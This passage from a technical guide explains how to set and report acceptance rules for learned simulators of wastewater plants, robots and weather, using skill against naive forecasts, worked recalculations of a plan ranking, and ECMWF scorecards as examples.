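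Engineers have mechanistic models of activated sludge that describe the biology in equations. An evaluator can calibrate one to the plant, run the same pairs of plans through it and the learned model, and compare the predicted differences. Simethy and colleagues didn't make this comparison. Mechanistic models also need testing because they have errors too, as Singh's physics model did at long horizons. Singh first checked that a controller known to walk also walked in the physics model, which it did in 79 of 80 episodes.

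Engineers can also use a physical model to test their method for training a simulator. The model generates artificial records, with a control system that reacts to the state as the real one does, and the engineers train the simulator on those records. Because they know the true effect of each control, they can calculate plan-difference skill directly. *ICare-DT* (2026) uses artificial patient records of this kind, in which the researchers set the effects of five treatments. If a training method recovers the wrong effect from artificial records with realistic controls, there is little reason to trust the effects it recovers from real records.

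## Setting the acceptance rule and reporting it to operators

For each cell, the evaluator now has a skill score with its interval, a raw error, and sometimes a count of missed events or a check on the effect of a plan. An acceptance rule determines whether the operator should see the simulator's prediction for that cell. The evaluator should write the rule down before scoring anything, because a rule written after seeing the scores can be chosen to pass almost any simulator.

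### Three conditions for each cell

A cell passes if all of these hold:

1. The lower end of the confidence interval for skill, measured against the strongest naive forecast, is above a chosen margin.
2. The error is within the operator's tolerance.
3. The simulator has passed every event test or plan-difference test that the operational question needs.

The error measure should match the feature of the curve that the decision depends on. For a limit on daily average ammonium, the measure should be the error in the daily average. For spike warnings, it could be the expense from the cost–loss model, with the tolerance stated as a number of missed spikes.

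A margin of zero requires only that the simulator be better than the naive forecast. A higher margin can be justified because a simulator costs money to maintain and its next retrained version may be worse. Across ten training runs at Avedøre, the aggregate error had a standard deviation of about 7%, so a simulator whose error is 5% below the naive forecast's could lose its advantage in one retraining. To remain at least as good as the naive forecast after a 7% rise in error, it needs a skill of at least 0.065 (author's calculation). Errors for single variables probably vary more than the aggregate error.

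Singh used a rule of this form when rounding the weights of rebuilt robot simulators to 8 bits to make the files smaller. The rounded copies had to keep at least 90% of the original skill at 368 steps. They kept 95.2%, and they passed because the whole interval, from 91.8% to 100.9%, was above 90%. If the interval had started at 85%, the verdict would have been "not settled".

A simulator with excellent accuracy can still fail the third condition. Before running the known walking controller inside the simulators built from scratch, Singh set two limits: the controller should fall in at most 10% of simulated episodes and follow its speed commands at least 80% as well as in the physics model. Eight steps ahead, one simulator had an error of 0.097 against 0.39 for the no-change forecast, a skill of 0.75 (author's calculation). But the controller fell in 15.5% of that simulator's episodes and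 followed its commands only 31% as well as in the physics model. After twice as much training, the simulator still missed both limits, at 26.6% and 49%.

The record of the rule should include the margin, the confidence level, the tolerances, the list of naive forecasts, the averaging method, the test dates and the treatment of crashed rollouts. It also needs a reliable date. One of Singh's decision rules entered the project's records 2.9 hours after the runs it governed had finished, and Singh withdrew the claim that it had been set in advance. For most plants, sending the record to a colleague before the test starts would be enough to establish the date.

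### A criterion fixed in advance for temperature forecasts

Goodarzvand Chegini and colleagues judged their temperature model by thresholds of this kind. The model is a physics-informed neural network, meaning that its training penalizes predictions that violate an equation, here one for how moving air carries heat. It forecasts air temperature one, two and three hours ahead. They compared it with persistence, two ordinary neural networks and an extrapolation of the recent trend.

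For the tests in Oklahoma, the network had to meet three thresholds:

- its average RMSE had to be at least 5% lower than the best rival's
- it had to win at least 67% of all cases
- it had to win at least 50% of the three-hour cases

Each test had 24 cases, from four starting times, two training seeds and three horizons. The best rival in each case was picked from the four after the outcome was known, which makes it harder to beat than any rival a forecaster could have picked in advance.

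In the first period, the network's error was 17.3% lower and it won 17 of the 24 cases, so it passed. The same thresholds then applied to a later period in Oklahoma, first with all the temperature data and then with only 25%, 10% or 5% of the locations. For Alabama and Montana, the criterion at three hours was instead an improvement of at least 5% and a lower error at three or more of the four starting times. The table shows how far the network's RMSE was below the best rival's.

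| Test | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours | Wins | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma, all locations | 8.1% | 14.7% | 23.8% | 18 of 24 cases | pass |
| Oklahoma, 25% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 16.9% | 18 of 24 cases | pass |
| Oklahoma, 10% | 1.8% | 6.3% | 15.1% | 15 of 24 cases | fail |
| Oklahoma, 5% | 1.4% | 9.1% | 14.6% | 17 of 24 cases | pass |
| Alabama, 10% | 4.6% | 11.3% | 19.7% | 3 of 4 starting times | pass |
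| Montana, nominally 10% | −8.4% | −14.0% | −17.5% | 1 of 4 starting times | fail |

The 10% network in Oklahoma failed only on the overall win rate. Goodarzvand Chegini and colleagues describe the 67% threshold as two-thirds of the cases, so one more win would have been enough to pass. The network with half as many observations passed, which suggests that the difference was due to chance. They reported the failure without changing the threshold.

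Win counts are a weak substitute for confidence intervals when there are so few starting times. A model as good as its rival would have a 31% chance of winning at three or more of four starting times (author's calculation). Acceptance therefore depends mostly on the 5% margin, and without an interval it is hard to say how securely the model cleared it.

The Oklahoma criterion also pools the three horizons. If the 5% margin were applied to each horizon separately, all the networks trained on a fraction of the locations would fail at one hour and pass at two and three hours, including the one that failed overall. In Alabama, the one-hour improvement was 4.6%, and the network did better in only three of the eight cases at that horizon. Reporting that the network is usable from hour two would tell an operator more than reporting a single pass.

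The model works at three fixed pressure levels. It failed in Montana because the ground there is higher, which put the lowest level below the surface or too close to it throughout the evaluated area. More testing in Oklahoma would not have revealed this, so a report to operators needs to list the conditions that the test didn't cover.

### The ranking of eight aeration plans

The wastewater simulator's plan ranking includes predicted nitrous oxide, which would fail the first condition. Simethy and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.25, although the simulator's nitrous oxide forecasts didn't meet the study's criterion against persistence.

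If the operator saw the naive forecast for nitrous oxide instead, that forecast would be the same for all eight plans and could not affect their ranking. Dropping nitrous oxide therefore gives the same ranking as applying the rule.

The published table contains enough detail to redo the calculation. Each plan's score is the weighted sum of its ammonium, nitrous oxide, oxygen violations and departure from the actual schedule, each rescaled so that the best plan gets 0 and the worst gets 1. For the plan that lowers the oxygen setpoint by 0.1 mg/L, the rescaled nitrous oxide value is

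$$n = \frac{0.083 - 0.058}{0.226 - 0.058} = 0.149,$$

which adds 0.037 to its score at a weight of 0.25. Without that term the score falls from 0.168 to 0.130. The winning plan, which smooths abrupt changes in the setpoint, has the lowest nitrous oxide of all, so it gains nothing from the removal and stays at 0.150. The two plans swap places.

| Plan | Published score | Without nitrous oxide | Without nitrous oxide or ammonium |
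|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed setpoint | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Setpoint −0.1 | 0.168 | 0.130 | 0.035 |
| Setpoint −0.2 in the first third | 0.255 | 0.206 | 0.059 |
| Valve −5 points | 0.332 | 0.263 | 0.049 |
| Actual schedule | 0.355 | 0.281 | 0.063 |
| Valve +5 points | 0.408 | 0.330 | 0.106 |
| Setpoint +0.2 in the first third | 0.773 | 0.527 | 0.171 |
| Setpoint +0.1 | 0.823 | 0.652 | 0.252 |

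(The last two columns are the author's calculation. The published inputs are rounded, so the recalculated scores could be off by a few thousandths, which is too little to reverse the swap.)

The smoothed plan loses its lead once the weight on nitrous oxide drops below about 0.13, roughly half its published value (author's calculation). Simethy and colleagues suggest raising that weight at plants whose priority is cutting greenhouse gases. This would widen the smoothed plan's lead based on a variable the simulator has shown no skill at predicting.

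The recalculation is limited because the persistence test used only 64 windows and measured the error of the whole predicted path, while the ranking uses the 95th percentile. A simulator that predicts every spike an hour late has a large path error but may still predict the percentile well. It may also rank the plans correctly even if all its predicted levels are wrong. The recalculation therefore shows that the choice of winner depends on an untested term, but it does not show that the lower setpoint is the better plan. Both plans also come from a single window, selected because it contained many phase changes.

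The ammonium predictions have a worse problem, because they fall when the oxygen setpoint goes down, although bacteria should remove less ammonium with less oxygen. The third condition therefore excludes the ammonium term too, and the smoothed plan drops from first to sixth (last column). Nobody has tested the predicted effect of a plan on oxygen either, so the condition also excludes that term. Only the penalty for departing from the actual schedule remains, so the actual schedule ranks first with a score of zero. Under this rule, the simulator gives the operator no reason to change the schedule.

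A shortlist of plans is more stable than a single top-ranked plan. In the original analysis, five plans are Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other plan is at least as good on every criterion and better on one. The same five remain efficient when nitrous oxide is excluded (author's calculation). If an engineer reviews all five instead of only the top plan, the decision depends less on the choice of weights, though the shortlist still depends on the doubtful ammonium predictions.

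### What the operator sees

An operator at the start of a shift needs the verdicts, not the intervals. Three labels are enough:

| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Use | All three conditions hold. |
| Use with caution | The simulator has passed the required tests, but either its skill is undecided (the interval includes the margin) or its skill is clear and its error is too large. |
| Show the naive forecast instead | Skill is clearly below the margin, the simulator hasn't passed a required test, or skill is undecided and the error is too large. |

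"Use with caution" should come with its reason, because the right response depends on it. If the evaluation hasn't settled whether the simulator beats the persistence forecast, the operator can treat the two as equally credible and look at both. If the simulator beats persistence but its error is too large, nobody should change the plan on its evidence alone, although it is the best forecast available.

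The invented scores for ammonium and solids in the earlier skill table can serve as an example. With a margin of 0.05 and a tolerance of 1.2 mg/L for ammonium, the operator would see this:

| | 1 hour ahead | 8 hours ahead | 24 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonium | Naive forecast: last reading, drifting to the average (typical error 0.5 mg/L) | Use (0.8 mg/L) | Use with caution: not clearly better than the average for the hour (1.05 mg/L) |
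| Suspended solids | – | Naive forecast: last reading (0.2 g/L) | – |

A dash marks a cell that no decision needs. When the naive forecast's error is also outside the tolerance, the table should include that error so that the operator knows the cell has no good forecast.

Underneath, the table needs a few lines about the test: which naive forecasts the simulator had to beat, when the test period was and how many separate stretches of time it contained, and which conditions it left out. For the Avedøre simulator, the published results would support something like this:

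| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Forecast under the usual control | Ammonium, nitrate and oxygen: use with caution. Nitrous oxide and solids: show the naive forecast. |
| Comparison of plans | No predicted differences shown, because no plan-difference test has been passed. |
| Reference | Persistence only |
| Test | 64 windows, from about November 2023 to June 2024 |
| Not covered | July to October, periods with missing readings, forecast inflow in place of recorded inflow, control plans the plant has rarely run |

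Ammonium, nitrate and oxygen get only a "caution" because nobody has compared their forecasts with a stronger naive forecast or stated a tolerance. Simethy and colleagues also write that the simulator suits some operational questions better than others, and that these boundaries "should be reported explicitly".

The display can adjust the labels automatically for conditions that change from hour to hour, such as sensor outages. When the same researchers hid the last 60 steps of ammonium readings from the simulator, its ammonium error rose by 2.2%. Hiding 180 steps of ammonium and oxygen readings raised it by 5.1%. They conclude that short outages need not rule out the simulator, but that operators should trust it less after long outages of several sensors. The software could change the label from "use" to "use with caution" during such an outage.

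### ECMWF's scorecards

The European weather centre, ECMWF, publishes the best-known tables of this kind. Its *Scorecard* for AIFS Single, the centre's learned model that issues one forecast at a time, compares version 2 with version 1.1 on forecasts started twice a day from January to March 2026. The rows are variables such as temperature and wind speed, most of them at several heights, and the columns cover eleven regions and ten horizons from one to ten days. Cells are blue where version 2 is better and red where it is worse. A frame marks differences significant at the 99.7% level, and a grey box covers any cell that isn't significant at 95%.

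Several of these features are worth copying. The scorecard shows the test dates and makes undecided cells easy to recognize. The strict level for frames is sensible with so many cells. Among 1,000 cells with no real difference, about 3 would get a frame by chance, compared with 50 at the 95% level (author's calculation). One view shows what fraction of the possible scores each cell contains, which would expose the gaps at a plant where nearly half the readings are missing. The scorecard also scores how much the forecasts vary, which helps reveal flattened forecasts. That score uses purple and green because more variation isn't always better.

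The ensemble scorecard has seven grades, from better at 99.7% confidence to worse at 99.7%, and ECMWF labels the middle one "not really any difference". Readers can click a cell to see the underlying curve.

But a scorecard, unlike an operator's table, compares a new model with its predecessor, so a blue cell means the new model is better than the old one, not necessarily that it beats climatology. The scorecard has no tolerances because ECMWF's thousands of users have different ones.

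ECMWF upgraded its physics-based ensemble in May 2026 even though some forecasts got worse. According to its *50r1 AIFS2 presentation*, the upgrade improved forecasts of near-surface temperature, humidity and cloud cover by 1 to 5%. Forecasts of near-surface temperature in the tropics got 1 to 5% worse, and those of wind and precipitation got 1 to 3% worse. That is a reasonable trade for a general service, but someone forecasting temperatures in Nairobi got worse forecasts. Plants have fewer users and can decide variable by variable, for example by keeping the old version for any variable that the new one predicts less well.

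Like a plant's list of conditions not covered, ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* warns users about faults that the scores don't make obvious. The first entry is specific enough for an operator to act on. It describes forecasts that are too smooth, which the page attributes to training on mean squared error. Features smaller than about 1,000 km are too weak, and the effect grows slightly with horizon, so a program that detects weather fronts by their sharp temperature changes will find fewer of them at longer horizons.

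### Keeping the labels up to date

Labels go out of date as the plant changes. The simplest check is to keep scoring both the simulator and the persistence forecast while the simulator is in service, over a moving window such as the last three months. The skill score alone isn't enough, because it changes when either forecast's error changes. For example, if the simulator's RMSE stays at 0.6 while persistence's falls from 1.0 to 0.7 in a calm season (invented figures), skill drops from 0.40 to 0.14, although the simulator is as accurate as before.

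Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) therefore plot both errors in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*. Their chart shows the 12-month moving average of the error in the height of the 500 hPa surface six days ahead, next to that of persistence. In the most recent year, the forecast error reached its lowest value in both hemispheres. In the north, persistence got worse, which points to a better model. In the south, persistence had also improved slightly, so easier weather probably helped. They also found that skill above persistence three to four weeks ahead had become large in recent winters, but mainly because persistence did badly in the absence of long-lasting weather patterns.

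A frozen model is another useful reference. ECMWF also scores forecasts made with the older, unchanging system behind its ERA5 reconstruction of past weather. When ECMWF's own rainfall forecasts began to get worse in 2022, so did the ERA5 forecasts, and Haiden and colleagues attribute the decline to variations in the weather. A plant can do the same with little extra work by keeping the first accepted version of its simulator running in the background. If both versions get worse, the plant or the weather has probably changed, but if only the current one does, the latest retraining is the likely cause.

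Scoring a simulator in service is more complicated than testing it on old data because operators can act on its forecasts. If the simulator predicts high ammonium and the operator adds air, the peak may never arrive, and the forecast will look wrong. The evaluator should rerun each forecast later with the controls the plant actually used and score that version.

The scores also come late, because a forecast for hour 33 can't be checked until hour 33. On the robot simulator, Singh tried several alarms that need no later readings, and none worked. One checked whether the predicted joint angles agreed with the predicted joint speeds. Its AUROC for detecting when the simulator had become worse than the no-change forecast was 0.54, about chance. Another, based on how fast small errors grow, did worse than counting the steps since the last measurement. Restarting the simulator from true readings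 on a fixed schedule also gave lower errors than restarting it whenever the joint-angle alarm went off.

Haiden and colleagues estimate that learned weather models lead ECMWF's physics-based model by about a third of a forecast day, and note that this lead tends to shrink unless developers retrain the models on recent data. At a plant, testing takes longer than retraining. CCSS-RS trains in 6.5 minutes, but running it on 10,000 test windows at 1.2 seconds each takes 3.3 hours on one processor (author's calculation). A simulator retrained on all data up to today also has no later data for testing. One solution is to run the new version alongside the old one for a few weeks and switch only if it still scores well.

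A simulator's inputs can change while the simulator stays the same. ECMWF's learned models start from the physics-based system's estimate of the current weather, and the May 2026 upgrade changed that estimate. The first AIFS comparison starts each version from the estimate of its own period, so it shows the total change that users will notice. A second version of ECMWF's *Scorecard* starts both models from the new estimate, which isolates the effect of the new model. ECMWF also published scorecards for the learned ensemble with the old and the new starting estimates. A plant that replaces its ammonium sensor and retrains in the same month should separate the two effects the same way.

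A plant that subtracts the simulator's average error from its forecasts also has to estimate that error again for each new version of the simulator. ECMWF's *Blog from May, 2026* (2026) describes recalibrating a rainfall correction with every new version of the physics-based model, which matters most when the new version changes how rain behaves.

Rounding the weights to 8 bits was safe for the rebuilt robot simulators. When Singh did the same to the simulator released by the robot's developers, its error at 100 steps rose from 0.40 to 1.21. The no-change forecast has an error of 0.80, so skill fell from 0.50 to −0.51 (author's calculation). Rounding to 16 bits did no measurable harm. The 8-bit copy's one-step error more than tripled, so even a one-step test would have caught the problem here. The cause is unknown, and the released model's training data may have included the test data.

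The saving from compression may not be worth the risk. On Singh's 2017 laptop, an 8-bit version of a rebuilt simulator took 34% longer per step than the original in ordinary use, and was 25% faster only after compiling. Anyone who compresses a simulator, or fine-tunes it briefly on new data, should treat the result as a new simulator and repeat the test at the horizons the operators use.

### Too much detail, or too strict

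Operators already watch dozens of readings and may not read another table, but skill can be reported more compactly. The European Environment Agency's *GloFAS forecast skill product* (2021) describes a skill summary for a global flood forecasting system. The summary gives each point on a river one number, the longest horizon, up to 30 days, at which the forecast's CRPS skill against persistence or climatology is above 0.5.

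One number works there because each point has one variable, the river's flow. A plant could do nearly as well with one useful horizon per variable, such as "ammonium: 12 hours". It can also put the labels on the forecast chart, with a solid line for "use", a dashed line for "use with caution" and a differently colored line where the naive forecast replaces the simulator's. Operators can then open the full table with one click, as at ECMWF. To test whether the labels improve operators' decisions, the evaluator could show operators past cases with and without the labels and compare their choices.

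The opposite worry is that a strict rule throws away information. A pass or fail can hinge on one case, as the Oklahoma results showed, and a simulator that loses to the naive forecast may still know something that the naive forecast doesn't. Suppose the naive forecast has an RMSE of 1.0 and the simulator 1.1, and neither has a constant error. If their errors have a correlation $\rho$, the best weighted average of the two has a mean squared error of

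$$\frac{\sigma_s^2\,\sigma_n^2\,(1-\rho^2)}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_n^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_s\sigma_n},$$

where $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_n$ are the two RMSEs. With $\rho = 0.5$, the blend has an RMSE of 0.90 and gives the simulator a weight of 0.41 (author's calculation). It beats the naive forecast by 10%, although the simulator alone has a skill of −0.10. With $\rho = 0.9$ the gain disappears.

Before showing the naive forecast, the evaluator should try blending it with the simulator's forecast, using weights fitted on an earlier period, and apply the same acceptance rule to the blend. A blend is less suitable for comparing plans because the naive forecast is the same under every plan. If the simulator's weight is 0.41, every predicted difference between plans shrinks to 41% of its size.

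Hiding a prediction can be dangerous when a missed event does much more harm than a false alarm. If the simulator predicts that ammonium will breach the permit limit in a cell marked "show the naive forecast instead", an operator would probably still want to know. The display could flag the prediction as unproven and suggest taking an extra sample, which costs little. It shouldn't do this in cells where the simulator has failed an event test, because staff would learn to ignore the flag after frequent false alarms.

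The main argument for a strict rule is trust. ECMWF's *Aim of the Forecaster User Guide* contains the line "A good forecast that is not trusted is a worthless forecast." An operator who has seen the simulator get nitrous oxide wrong several times may stop believing its ammonium curve too, even if that curve is good. Strictness also does less harm if the simulator keeps making the predictions hidden from operators, because those predictions can still be scored, and a cell that starts to pass on new data can get its "use" label back.
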